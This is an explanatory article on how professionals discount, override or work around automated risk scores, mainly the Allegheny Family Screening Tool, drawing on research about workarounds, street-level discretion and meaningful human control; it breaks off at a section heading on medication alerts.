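# How professionals and users work around automated systems to keep meaningful human control

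## Automated decisions, workarounds and meaningful human control

Many organisations now use automated systems when they decide cases about people. An automated system is software that produces a score, ranking, alert, recommendation or decision, using either fixed rules or a statistical model fitted to past data. Child welfare agencies use such systems to sort reports of abuse, hospitals to spot patients who are getting worse, courts to estimate whether a defendant will return for trial, and delivery platforms to assign work. Some systems decide alone, while others provide decision support, meaning that a person should weigh the output before deciding.

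People who work with automated systems, or are subject to their decisions, often use them in ways the designers did not plan. They ignore a score, overrule it, change the input data, keep their own notes or settle the matter outside the system. Official procedure allows some of this. The rest are workarounds, which are deliberate departures from a system's designed or prescribed use to reach a goal that the system blocks or serves badly. Researchers have studied workarounds since the 1980s, mainly as a matter of efficiency and safety. Workarounds now also matter for human oversight, in which people monitor an automated system and can correct or stop it, because lawmakers and agencies increasingly rely on people to catch a system's mistakes.

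### A high score and a child who seems safe

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) since August 2016. The tool gives a risk score to reports to the county's child maltreatment hotline, and staff use the score when deciding which reports to investigate.

Suppose a teacher calls about two brothers who have come to school hungry and unwashed for a week. The call screener asks questions, looks up the family's records, learns that a grandmother has just moved in to help, and concludes that the boys are safe. The screener then runs the AFST, which returns a score of 19 out of 20.

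State law requires staff to investigate any report that alleges abuse or severe neglect, whatever the score. For less acute matters, such as most neglect, truancy or a parent's drug use, the screener and a supervisor may close the report without an investigation. These less acute reports, which include the brothers' case, are the only ones in which the score can change the decision to investigate. They made up about 82 per cent of all reports after the tool was introduced, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2024).

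De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, describe the tool as the county first deployed it. It contained two models. A placement model estimated the probability that the authorities would remove a child from home, and a re-referral model estimated the probability that someone would report the child again, in both cases within two years. The software turned each probability into a whole number from 1 to 20 by rank, so that a score of 20 put a child in the highest twentieth of cases. (It did not mean that removal was certain, or even likely.) The software did this for every child on the report and showed the screener only the highest number. With P for a placement score and R for a re-referral score, the number on the screen for two children was

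S = max(P₁, R₁, P₂, R₂).

*Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with two children. The older scores 12 for placement and 15 for re-referral, and the younger scores 7 and 11. The screener sees 15, the highest of the four, so a single high score is enough to give the family a high score.

A separate rule used only the placement scores. If any child on the report scored 18 or more, the screen displayed the label "mandatory screen-in", and the screener needed a supervisor's approval to close the report. Despite the label, supervisors could override the requirement at their discretion, and the county documented and reviewed each override, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019).

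If the brothers' 19 is a placement score, the label appears and a supervisor has to agree before the report can close. If it is a re-referral score and both placement scores are below 18, no label appears and the ordinary discretion applies. A high re-referral score could also have an innocent source. Vaithianathan and colleagues later acknowledged that it might reflect a custody dispute in which people kept calling about the same issue.

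The screener and the models also worked from different evidence. The first version used county records of child welfare contacts, jail bookings, juvenile probation, public benefits and mental health services, but not the allegation itself. The screener had heard the allegation and little else that was new. The county intended this division and chose to predict what its report calls "long arc" risk, so that the score would complement staff who focused on the immediate complaint. A screener can therefore be right that the boys are safe this week even when the model correctly predicts that families with such records often come back to the agency's attention. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that the score is only one factor relevant to an investigation, and that nobody expects workers to follow it every time.

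The county's historical data give a rough idea of how often a screener who doubts the mandatory label would be right. About 24 per cent of referrals fell in the group that would carry the label. About 22 per cent of referrals in that group were followed by a child's placement in care within two years, compared with about 2 per cent in the low-risk group. The models clearly separated higher from lower risk, but most families above the threshold did not lose a child to care in that time. Placement is an imperfect measure of danger, since it depends on what the agency does as well as on what happens at home. A screener also cannot tell from these figures whether a particular family is one that would lose a child to care.

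The county replaced this version in December 2018. Version 2 added the allegation to the data and dropped the re-referral model, partly because screening staff were less likely to see its high-scoring cases as worth investigating. Defaults replaced the "mandatory" label. If a report scored above 17 and included a child aged 16 or younger, a high-risk protocol sent it to investigation unless a supervisor overrode the default and justified this in writing. If it scored below 11 and every child was at least 12, staff saw a recommendation to close it. The developers put 24 per cent of referrals in the high-risk group and 4 per cent in the low-risk group. They left the other 72 per cent to the full discretion of staff, who saw the score without any recommendation.

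The tool is still in service. An undated page on the county's website, Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, was online in late October 2026 and describes the AFST as a current aid that supports but does not replace professional judgement. The page gives no version number. It refers to the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm" within two years, which is less precise than the outcome developers trained version 2 to predict, court-ordered removal from home.

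### What counts as a workaround

If the supervisor approves and the report closes, the decision is an override, because it goes against the score through a process the county created for that purpose. It would be a workaround if the screener got the same result by leaving a relative with a jail record off the report to lower the score.

*A chronology of definitions* traces the concept of a workaround to Les Gasser's 1986 research on computing in everyday work. Gasser saw that when people's tools or time were inadequate for a task, they adjusted the work, added resources or worked around the system. One workaround was to enter hot pipes as cold ones in engineering software, because users knew it otherwise gave wrong answers.

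*Theory of Workarounds* (Alter, 2014) offers the broadest definition in common use. A workaround is a "goal-driven adaptation, improvisation, or other change" to an existing way of working, meant to get past something that people perceive as keeping them from a result they want. The obstacle can be a broken scanner, a missing data field, a management rule or an established habit. The goal can be the organisation's or the worker's own. The obstacle need not be real. Alter mentions computer users who put credit card details in the wrong field because they did not know where the right one was.

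Ejnefjäll and Ågerfalk (2019), in *Conceptualizing Workarounds*, thought this definition too broad. They reviewed 84 papers from information systems research and found that "workaround" did not always refer to the same behaviour. From the cases in those papers, they developed a narrower definition, in which something blocks the designed path to a goal and people take another path to the same goal while the block stays at least partly in place. Hospital staff who share passwords because logging in takes too long fit this definition, since the patient gets treated and the login rule remains. In the cases they reviewed, people used the official system in a way its designers did not intend, bypassed it altogether, or used it properly alongside something else, such as a spreadsheet.

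The two definitions differ over the words "same goal". Alter counts it as a workaround when doctors choose a diagnosis code because it pays better, and says that a workaround may be fraudulent. Ejnefjäll and Ågerfalk exclude such cases. They also reject an example from another study, in which hospital employees looked up the medical records of a congresswoman who had been shot. The system had no designed path for satisfying curiosity about a patient, so the employees had nothing to work around.

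The narrower test seems more useful for questions of human control because it depends on whether the person is still pursuing the purpose the system is meant to serve. But it is hard to apply. A screener might lower a score to spare a family a pointless investigation or to get through the queue before the end of a shift, and the database entry would look the same. Agencies also have several purposes. Allegheny County wants to find children in danger and avoid needless investigations, so a worker who serves one of these aims may be undermining the other.

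Both definitions require intent, so they exclude errors, such as when a screener mistypes a birth date and accidentally changes the score. They differ on sabotage. Alter's definition excludes attacks by outsiders but could include insiders who act against their employer. Ejnefjäll and Ågerfalk exclude sabotage by anyone, including an employee who admitted to bringing computer viruses to work from a child's machine.

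Management approval does not determine whether a practice is a workaround or an override. Ejnefjäll and Ågerfalk found organisations in which managers knew about a workaround and accepted it because repairing the software would have cost too much. The researchers still call this a workaround because the flaw remained. An override is a route that the organisation provides in advance, usually with conditions about who may use it and what they must record.

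Discounting, in which a worker sees the output but gives it little or no weight, is a borderline case of a workaround. Where staff have full discretion, a screener who considers a score of 12 and finds it uninformative has broken no rule. Someone who never looks at the scores has departed from the prescribed use, but the decision record may not show it. The caseworkers studied in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) disregarded scores in the middle of the range and attended to the extremes.

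### From obstacle to workaround

Alter also describes how a workaround comes about. Managers' and designers' intentions for a system, workers' own goals and values, and earlier improvisations all shape a structure of rules, performance targets, monitoring and rewards. Within that structure, a worker meets an obstacle and perceives a need to get round it. The worker thinks of possible workarounds and weighs the benefits and drawbacks of each, how likely someone is to notice and whether it is right. The worker then either chooses one and carries it out or gives up the idea. A workaround has immediate consequences and sometimes affects other people's work too.

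In the brothers' case, the obstacle is the label on the screen, and the screener's goal is to spare the family an investigation that seems pointless. The screener could ask the supervisor for an override, which takes time and exposes the screener's judgement to review. The screener could also let the investigation go ahead and tell the investigator informally that there is little to find, or alter the report and run the tool again.

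That last option requires knowing how the score is calculated, and the design had already ruled out one version of it. Staff told the developers that the choice between recording a child as a "victim" or as an "other child" was somewhat arbitrary, so the developers scored every child the same way, and changing the label would not affect the score. Removing a person from the report still could, because the software used data on everyone listed. But the county recorded each run, including the values of more than 800 variables per person, so a second run with a different list of people would show up in the records. In Alter's terms, the monitoring system makes this workaround riskier and requesting an override more attractive by comparison.

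Whether the block is there on purpose also matters. Ejnefjäll and Ågerfalk distinguish intentional obstacles from unintentional ones. Hospitals deliberately slow nurses down when they require a second nurse to confirm a high-risk drug, because the delay prevents errors. A scanner that keeps losing its wireless connection also slows nurses down, but that delay serves no purpose. A nurse in a hurry may find both equally annoying, but working around the scanner may do no harm, while working around the second check removes a protection. The supervisor's approval in Allegheny County is also an intentional obstacle, meant to make closing a high-scoring report harder than closing other reports.

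Alter's theory is more useful for organizing the subject than as an established account of how workarounds happen. It assumes that people identify a problem and choose fairly rationally among solutions, which may not describe a nurse who improvises within seconds. Alter built the theory from more than 300 articles and adjusted it until it fitted their examples, so that fit is weak evidence for it. The articles included no accounts of workarounds that people considered and then dropped. Ejnefjäll and Ågerfalk found several papers that cited Alter's definition but none that used the theory. The literature they reviewed traced workarounds to poor fit between systems and work, or to pressure from above that conflicted with actual working conditions, but it gave much less attention to whether the results were good.

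### Discretion and where it went

How much a worker needs a workaround depends on how much discretion the rules already leave, meaning how much room the worker has to choose between courses of action within them. The standard account is Michael Lipsky's 1980 book *Street-Level Bureaucracy*. Lipsky studied teachers, police officers, welfare workers and others who deal directly with the public, and argued that their daily decisions in effect become the policy that citizens receive. A legislature may promise help to neglected children, but the help a family gets depends on who answers the phone and how much time that person has.

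Lipsky did not think better rules could remove this discretion, since the situations are too varied to write down in advance and much of the work requires responding to a particular person. He also saw its faults. Frontline workers face more demand than they can meet, so they ration their time, favour cases that are likely to go well and fall back on stereotypes. The discretion that lets a screener notice the grandmother can also be used to dismiss a family out of prejudice. Allegheny County based its case for the AFST on such faults. It could not ensure that staff used the available records consistently, so a father's recent criminal record might weigh heavily in one decision and go unnoticed in the next.

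Computers changed who holds discretion. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, a 2002 article by Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis, describes this shift, with Dutch student grants and traffic fines as its main examples. In the street-level bureaucracy that Lipsky described, an official met the citizen and judged the case. In a screen-level bureaucracy, the official still handles cases but enters the facts into a program that structures the decision. In a system-level bureaucracy, software handles nearly all cases from start to finish, and the remaining staff build the system, manage it or answer questions from the public. For example, a camera photographs a speeding car, and a computer finds the owner and issues a fine. People still exercise judgement, but they do so earlier, when they turn the law into code that applies to everyone.

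The AFST is mostly a screen-level arrangement, since a person takes each decision with the score in view, but much of the judgement moved to its designers. They and the county chose which outcomes to predict and decided to show the highest score in a family rather than, say, the average. They set the threshold for the mandatory label to capture as many as possible of the children who had died or nearly died from maltreatment, and it captured 49 per cent of them. They selected variables for the models using statistical cut-offs that they described in their report as "rather arbitrary". None of this is improper, and the county published it, which many agencies would not have done. But a screener who disagrees with one of these choices cannot change it from the hotline desk. The screener can only depart from its result in a single case, by an override if there is one and perhaps by a workaround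 if there is not.

Staff can also influence the system. The re-referral model was removed from version 2 partly because its high scores did not match the cases that screening staff found worrying. Their disagreement reached people who could change the system, and the change applied to every later report.

### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. The British organisation Article 36 brought it into circulation in 2013, and diplomats took it up the following year at United Nations talks in Geneva. The word "meaningful" was meant to exclude cases where human control is only a formality, such as when a person presses a button whenever a computer recommends an attack, without understanding the situation.

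That made clear what to avoid but left the positive requirement vague. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to define that requirement in their 2018 article *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They adapted John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's philosophical theory of moral responsibility and set two conditions.

They call one of them tracking, which means that the behaviour of the whole system, people and machines together, must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the humans who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of the situation. If those reasons or facts changed in a way that matters, the outcome should change too. Tracking can fail in the re-referral model. The county's reason for investigating is danger to a child, but a run of calls from quarrelling relatives could raise the score even if the danger hasn't changed. A screener who recognises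 the pattern and closes the report brings the outcome back into line with the county's reason.

The other condition, tracing, requires that the outcome can be traced back to at least one person involved in designing or using the system. That person must understand what the system can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Software that reliably did what its makers wanted could still fail this condition if its designers knew nothing about the hotline and the screeners knew nothing about the model. In Allegheny County, the screeners had three hours of training on what the model was, how its makers built it and how well it predicted. It is debatable whether that is enough for a screener to answer for a decision in which the score played a part. A supervisor who signs an override with written reasons more clearly meets the condition.

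Neither tracking nor tracing requires a person to intervene in every decision, and a person's involvement is not enough to meet either condition. This makes the idea useful for studying workarounds. A workaround may improve tracking when the worker knows something about the case that the system does not register, but damage tracing when nobody can later find out who changed the result or why.

### What an overseer needs

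Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven consider the whole system, while Sarah Sterz, Kevin Baum and colleagues focus on the individual overseer in their 2024 paper *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, written with the oversight duties of the European Union's AI Act in mind. They argue that a person can oversee a system effectively only with enough causal power over the system and its effects, suitable epistemic access to the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. In their view, the first three conditions make the person morally responsible for the outcome. They add fitting intentions because someone can be fully responsible and still pursue the wrong goal.

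Causal power means that the overseer can change what happens. The AFST supervisor has it for a labelled report, while the screener can only ask. Epistemic access means knowing, or being able to find out, what matters for the decision: the facts of the case, what the score predicts and where it tends to go wrong. A screener who reads a score of 19 out of 20 as a 95 per cent chance of abuse lacks it, however good the family's records are. For a time, a technical fault also made some of the displayed scores wrong. Self-control is the ability to act on one's own judgement, which exhaustion or severe pressure can take away. A supervisor who approves every investigation so that nobody can blame the office if a child is hurt may have power, knowledge and self-control, but not the intentions that the role demands.

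The most familiar threat to meaningful human control is automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output despite available evidence that it is wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues distinguish two forms: failing to act because the system raised no alarm, and acting on a mistaken recommendation. They also discuss algorithm aversion, in which people who have seen a system err stop using it even where it would help them. The screener in the brothers' case could show either. Sending the family to investigation without considering the grandmother would be automation bias, while closing the report because last month's 19 came to nothing would be closer to aversion.

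Workarounds complicate the four conditions because they can shift power and knowledge between people. A screener who quietly takes a name off the report gains causal power that the county meant to reserve for the supervisor. The supervisor now sees an unremarkable score and no sign of disagreement, and so has lost the epistemic access needed to check the decision.

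## Reading, testing and discounting the system's output

Outsiders can hardly tell when a worker discounts a score, because the official record shows the score and the decision but not how much the score influenced the decision. To study discounting, researchers have had to sit beside workers, film their meetings or interview them afterwards.

The two closest accounts come from child welfare. *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) reports about 37.5 hours of observation and interviews with nine call screeners and four supervisors who used the AFST. The researchers watched screeners take 32 calls, seven of which led to a recommendation with the tool, and watched two supervisors make 14 decisions.

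Wildeman, Martin Eiermann and two other co-authors studied meetings, filmed by Douglas County, Colorado, in which teams of caseworkers sort maltreatment reports. They used verbatim transcripts of 41 usable recordings, covering 207 reports. The county chose at random which teams could see a risk score from its tool, the Douglas County Decision Aide. The tool used 460 variables to predict whether a child would enter out-of-home care within two years, and showed the result as a number from 1 to 20. At the time, a child with a score of 20 had a 35 per cent chance of placement, compared with less than 5 per cent for a child with a score below 9.

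### Forming a view and comparing it with the score

Douglas County told its teams to reach a decision before looking at the system's score. On average, a team spent about three minutes reading the family's history, four and a half minutes on the new report and just under three minutes discussing it. The team had usually taken a position by the time it opened the score and made its final decision.

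Allegheny's screeners also gathered information about the case before they ran the tool, much of it from phone calls. Kawakami and colleagues noticed that the screeners reasoned about causes. One screener saw that a parent had a criminal history followed by a clean decade, and concluded that the old record was irrelevant to the child's safety. In another case, the score seemed high mainly because the report listed the child's father. The screener knew that the father was in jail and had no contact with the child, and the staff overrode the score. Such knowledge could also count against a family. Staff once investigated a report with a low score because the caller had described worrying details about a relative who was visiting the child, and the software had no data on the visit.

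Wildeman and colleagues never saw a team in Douglas County question a score that matched its own view. Caseworkers remarked that a low number "sounds about right" and went on to the next report. This weakens discounting as a check on the system, because a team and a model can make the same mistake. For example, both may underestimate the risk to a child whose family has no history with the agency.

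Scores in the middle of the range puzzled people. One team, unsure about a complicated report, opened the score for guidance and found an 8, which seemed to them as inconclusive as their own view. Another caseworker called a 12 a "very neutral number". Teams had to either assign a report or close it, and a middling score did not help them choose. The screen also showed the predicted placement rate at each score, so a team could have agreed to always investigate above a certain rate, but none of the transcripts show anyone doing this. Allegheny's workers generally disregarded scores between about 10 and 14 for much the same reason.

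Ignoring mid-range scores is partly sensible, since predicted risk in Douglas County differed only moderately across the middle of the scale. But workers most wanted help with doubtful cases. Under the second version of Allegheny County's tool, most referrals came with a score but no recommendation, and many of those scores may have had little effect on anyone.

### Learning what drives the score

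To judge whether a score is too high, a worker needs some idea of what it should be. Screeners in Allegheny County would informally "gamble" on the score before they ran the tool. Caseworkers in Douglas County did the same. One guessed 8, then learned that the tool's score was 15. The caseworker asked whether the family had much history, heard that it was not too bad, and stuck with 8.

The game also filled a gap in training. Allegheny County published detailed documentation of the AFST online but deliberately told its own staff little about it, because the tool's designers and administrators feared that workers who understood the model would manipulate the data. Years after the county introduced the tool, most of the workers Kawakami and colleagues met knew very little about how it worked, and one screener asked the interviewer to explain it.

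So screeners and supervisors tested the tool by leaving one relative out of the calculation, noting the score, then putting the relative back and running it again. The difference gave a rough measure of how much that person's records affected the score. They did this to learn about the tool, whereas a worker who leaves the relative out for good is changing the data to get a result. Workers had little room for such tests because the AFST read from saved referral records that staff had to keep accurate.

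Workers were often right about what affected the score. They correctly believed that repeated reports and younger children raised it. They also believed that every additional person on a report raised it, which was true of parents and alleged perpetrators but not of children, whose number had a negative weight in the model. Some still thought public benefit records affected the score, though the county had removed them from the model in November 2018. One screener told the researchers that the allegations made no difference, then re-ran an old truancy case with new allegations of substance abuse and neglect and saw the score rise. A supervisor saw a score drop from 14 to 7 although nothing in the data seemed to have changed. Experiences like these made some workers think the tool was unreliable.

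### Explaining the gap

A worker who disagrees with the score needs a reason to follow either it or their own judgment. In Allegheny County, the most convincing reason to discount the score involved repeated calls from parents in custody disputes, which staff called retaliation reports. One screener said that after enough of these calls, the score would be high enough to call for an investigation whatever the latest one alleged. Screeners who had spoken to the people involved could recognise the feud and set the score aside. They were right that past reports raised the score, and they knew something about where the reports came from that the model could not take into account.

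Explanations in Douglas County were more mixed. Caseworkers said that the tool gave too much weight to the past or to particular factors such as alcohol, or that it missed context. One team closed a report with a score of 19 because the agency had already investigated the parents' earlier substance use. Another closed a report of suspected neglect that also scored 19. A caseworker pointed out that the boy did not seem malnourished, that he had soap, if only in small pieces, and that he had eventually got home from school that day. This could be a fair account of a poor household or a very low standard of care, and the transcripts do not show which.

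Some of the explanations were also wrong about how the tool worked. Caseworkers could see parents' court records and tended to assume that the software used them too, but it did not. One caseworker expected a high score because a parent had been involved with the criminal justice system, which could not have affected it.

A worker can misunderstand how the model works and still make the right decision. But workers can dismiss almost any high score as "just the history", because most of the model's data is history. When they suspect a retaliation report, screeners can check whether the callers are feuding parents. A worker who knows only that the family has a long file can't tell whether the score is inflated or accurate.

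Disagreement was sometimes about the score's purpose. Allegheny's staff saw their job as making sure children were safe now, while the score estimated risk over the next two years. Some accepted that a longer view could complement theirs but did not know how to combine the two. Others rejected basing decisions on long-term risk at all. One screener argued that the agency's involvement itself raises the risk of removal, because only the agency can remove children. A worker who discounts the score on these grounds is disputing the county's policy in individual cases, and may have no special knowledge of the family.

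### How often the score changed the decision

In the Douglas County transcripts, Wildeman and colleagues found only two reports on which a high score changed the outcome, both times toward more scrutiny of the family. In one, a team had decided to close an allegation of physical abuse that lacked important details. After seeing a score of 16, a caseworker returned to the child's lacerations, which might have come from scratching, though nobody could rule out abuse. In the other, the team had closed a report of sexual abuse because the child already had an open case. A score of 20 made one caseworker uncomfortable, and the team messaged the colleagues handling that case to propose a single investigation.

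The researchers also used a logistic regression to test whether decisions followed the scores, and found no significant association (coefficient −0.02, standard error 0.04). They took this to confirm that teams kept to their own judgement, but the result is weaker evidence than it seems. With that standard error, the data are compatible with a ten-point rise in the score cutting the odds of an investigation by more than half, or raising them by about 80 per cent. A team's decisions could also be associated with the score even if it ignored the score completely, if the team itself noticed the same risks. Comparing teams with and without the score is a better test, and the larger trial in the county gave some evidence that access to the score made staff slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases.

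Wildeman and colleagues found no principled resistance to scoring. The caseworkers consulted the score when the procedure required it, enjoyed it when it matched their own judgment and did not treat it as a threat to their authority. The researchers caution that they studied one county soon after the tool arrived, that the county has since updated the tool, and that the caseworkers knew about the cameras.

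Workers' own accounts are a poor guide to the score's influence. Several of Allegheny's staff said the score never changed their recommendations. Kawakami and colleagues then watched one of them switch from closing a report to recommending an investigation after seeing a high score, although it was below the level that triggered the protocol. All four supervisors and several screeners did say they used the score when unsure, and one screener followed it more often when in a hurry. Another found it useful for reports about dirty houses, where screeners could mistake a personal reaction for a judgement about risk.

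More recent evidence shows that a score can change decisions more than it did in Douglas County. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised evaluation of 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors received a score alongside the usual case records. Access to the score increased foster care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the others. Timing may matter, because the teams in Douglas County had already debated the case and reached an answer before they saw the score. This is only a guess, since the two counties also differ in other ways.

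Effects elsewhere appear modest. In *Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact*, Eiermann (2024) used data from 121 counties in eight states and found that adopting such tools during investigations reduced confirmed maltreatment findings by around 1 per cent. This average could reflect many workers ignoring the score and a few following it closely.

### Pressure to agree

Workers can discount a score only if their organisation lets them. Staff in Allegheny County knew that an analytics team met monthly to discuss how often staff overrode the high-risk protocol. Nobody had told them what rate was acceptable, but in some months they sensed that they had exceeded it. Some admitted occasionally agreeing with the tool against their own judgement. One supervisor described discussing this with screeners who saw no safety concern, because "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool".

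The caseworkers who had to carry out the investigations exerted the opposite pressure. They did not see the scores and complained to a supervisor about cases that looked pointless. During the researchers' visit, this supervisor closed a report with a score of 13, reasoning that caseworkers already had enough to do. The supervisor discounted the score partly to protect colleagues' time, a familiar kind of rationing in frontline work that has little to do with what the model misses about a child.

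Workers could also type comments on a score they thought was wrong. Several stopped, saying the replies, when any came, explained why the score was right. Some found the replies hostile. By the time of the study, workers believed they disagreed with the tool less often than before, and they discussed its behaviour with one another less. Someone who looked only at their decisions might have concluded that they had come to trust the tool.

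### Judges and police officers

Judges have more standing than hotline staff, and many have disregarded scores more openly. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 23 judges and other court officials in Pennsylvania about a new risk assessment for sentencing. The judges overwhelmingly ignored it and called it "useless", "boring" and "a waste of time". Pruss attributes this more to organisational factors than to distrust of algorithms. Counties had different customs for the reports judges read before sentencing, and the state's sentencing commission had altered the instrument after years of opposition.

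Other fieldwork found more hostility. In *Technologies of Crime Prediction*, Brayne and Christin (2021) compared a large urban police department with a midsized criminal court. People in both resented the software because they feared it would deskill them and let managers watch them more closely. They responded by putting off or minimising use of the tool (foot-dragging) and by making the data it collected less useful (data obfuscation). Christin had earlier compared court staff with web journalists in *Algorithms in practice* (2017) and found foot-dragging, gaming and open criticism in both groups. Foot-dragging is close to discounting, although someone who drags their feet may never have looked at the output. Gaming and obfuscation alter what goes into the system or what managers can learn from it.

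*The uberization of policing* (2020) reports that many police officers were sceptical of predictions because they understood in detail how errors and biases in the input data could distort them. They had better grounds for doubt than the AFST's screeners, since police officers produce much of the data that such software uses. Only a few officers expressed reluctance to use the predictions at all.

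A professional can also discount a score in some cases and rely on it in others. Esthappan (2024), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, interviewed 27 judges in four large American criminal courts about hearings that decide whether a defendant waits for trial in jail. These hearings typically last about five minutes. The judges invoked risk scores selectively, to justify harsher conditions when under pressure from heavy caseloads, conflicting legal duties, or public scrutiny. The judge then keeps control of the decision, but the score makes it look more objective than it was.

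Esthappan also cites Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), who found that judges were more likely to depart from scores in a punitive direction after a prominent event, such as the arrest of an unrelated released defendant for a violent crime. Such an event tells the judge nothing new about the current defendant, so the finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that people depart from scores because they know more about the case.

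### When professionals question the output

Radiologists can often check a machine's finding against the image that produced it. *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) reports on a study of 40 radiologists in three departments of a large American teaching hospital. Fieldwork began in January 2019 and included more than 500 hours of observation. Each department used a neural network that gave no reasons for its results. As in Douglas County, the radiologists formed their own judgement before they looked at the tool's result, which usually differed from theirs in all three departments.

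The lung cancer specialists investigated the differences. When the tool circled a possible nodule, a small growth that may or may not be cancer, the radiologist zoomed in on the spot, scrolled through the neighbouring slices, changed the contrast and looked up older scans. One doctor examined three circles he had not expected, rejected one and added the other two to his diagnosis. Another found that two marked areas were normal parts of the ribcage. These checks, which Lebovitz and colleagues call "AI interrogation practices", let the doctors find out whether anything was there, but not why the tool had marked the spot.

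Breast radiologists rarely did this. They had over 100 patients a day and spent less than three minutes on each, and the tool marked many spots that they had already judged harmless. They glanced at these marks and dismissed them. One said, "I blow so many things off." They also gave little weight to the absence of a mark. If an unmarked area worried them, they still sent the patient for further tests.

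The doctors who estimated bone age from a child's hand X-ray had welcomed their tool and had less doubt about their own readings. But the tool reported ages in years and months, while their reference book had one picture for each year, and they could not see how it could be so precise. When they disagreed with it, they checked the X-ray against the book again, having nothing else to consult, and seldom changed their minds.

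These differences had little to do with attitude, since all three departments were positive about new technology. Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that they depended on whether the tool reduced the doctors' uncertainty, how much time the doctors had and how rich their other evidence was. A radiologist reading a CT scan has hundreds of images to check, while a doctor assessing bone age has one X-ray of a hand. A hotline screener with a score of 19 is closer to the bone-age doctor, because the score doesn't identify anything specific in the family's file. This may be why screeners resorted to removing relatives and running the tool again.

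Lebovitz and colleagues argue that professionals who accept or ignore results without reflection are in effect working under automation, whatever the organisation calls it. This is convincing for acceptance, but it fits less well with the breast and bone-age departments, which mostly ignored the tool and decided alone. Professionals there still used their own judgement, though it took longer and gained nothing from the software.

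The tools in that study are now several years old, but specialists still disagree about how doctors and software should share the work. In July 2025 Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol argued in an editorial that radiology was stuck "between distrust and dependence", and they called for a clear separation of roles, according to RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025). *Critical Engagement* (2025) argues nearly the opposite, that designers should make medical AI understandable enough for clinicians to question its recommendations, because doing so can improve their own practice. If Rajpurkar and Topol are right, doctors should less often have to weigh a machine's output against their own judgment.

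### Whether discounting keeps control

The case for discounting a score is strongest when the worker has relevant information that the system lacks. This was true of the jailed father and the feuding parents, and in both cases setting the score aside improved tracking in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's sense.

Workers may be in this position less often than it seems. In a field experiment with 4,681 reported families, *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) tested a score that used only past child welfare records, all of which the workers could already read. But a team with twelve minutes for a report may not have read the whole file or may have given it the wrong weight, and correcting for this is a main reason to have a score. A worker who dismisses the score as "just history" could be dismissing something in the file that nobody had time to notice. So besides knowing the family,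 the worker needs some idea of what the score already includes, which Allegheny County chose to withhold from its staff.

Discounting does worse on tracing, the requirement that someone can answer for the outcome. Suppose a report scores 16 and the screener recommends an investigation. The record looks the same whether the screener agreed with the score, never considered it, or followed it against their own judgement. Neither a supervisor reviewing the file nor a parent who wants to challenge the decision can tell which happened. The case of the screener who denied any influence and then changed a recommendation suggests that screeners may not know either. Brayne and Christin conclude that predictive tools move discretion to parts of an organisation where it is less visible and therefore less accountable.

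Staff who discount a system's output without reporting the problem also keep the system from improving. If Allegheny's staff had quietly ignored the re-referral scores, the designers would have had less reason to drop that model, and each new screener would have had to discover the problem alone.

An agency could detect when workers discount a score by recording their provisional decision before the score appears and comparing it with the final one. Teams in Douglas County already made a provisional decision before seeing the score, and the recordings let researchers see when the score changed it. But workers would know that someone was counting their disagreements, and in Allegheny County that knowledge led some workers to agree with scores they thought were wrong.

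## Formal overrides and the limits placed on them

A formal override, unlike discounting, leaves a record that lets a supervisor or auditor see who departed from the output and why. But disagreeing openly takes time and can expose the worker to blame, and these two deterrents largely determine how often workers override the system. In most hospitals studied, doctors override more than half of medication alerts, while counsellors in Polish job centres overrode a computed profile in fewer than one case in a hundred.

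### What an override involves

A blood-clot alert at a London teaching hospital shows the basic sequence of a formal override. When a doctor tried to prescribe a medicine for a patient whose clotting risk nobody had assessed, the alert blocked the prescription until the doctor either filled in the assessment or pressed an override button and gave a reason. In *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*, Bell, Garfield and colleagues (2018) observed 18 staff on the hospital's cardiac wards as they dealt with this alert and one other.

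Some organisations involve a second person in overrides. Allegheny County, for example, required a supervisor's approval to close a report with the mandatory label. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) used a risk tool when deciding whether to detain people facing deportation. Officers and supervisors who disagreed with the tool had to type an explanation on the input screen, according to *The Human Factor*. ICE also recorded each person's risk classification, the tool's initial recommendation, the final decision and its date, according to a court declaration from the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU, 2020). Managers can use such data to count how often staff depart from the tool's recommendations.

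Each step burdens the worker. An alert interrupts other work, and judging whether it is right takes attention. Giving a reason may take one click on a menu or several minutes of typing. Asking for approval uses a colleague's time and can prompt questions. If the case later goes badly, the log can also be used against the worker, since it shows that they overruled the system. A worker who followed the system's output can cite it in their defense.

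Following the system also takes effort, and the amount depends on the system. Agreeing with a computed score or profile usually takes one click and no explanation. Dismissing a medication alert often takes only seconds, while complying with it may require the doctor to cancel the order, find another drug or complete a form. The same time pressure can therefore lead to a great many overrides in one workplace and almost none in another.

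Even a quick override can go wrong. The London alert came up for every medicine, and one doctor entering a series of prescriptions forgot to press the override button for one of them. The doctor found out when a colleague asked about the patient's missing potassium.

### Medication alerts

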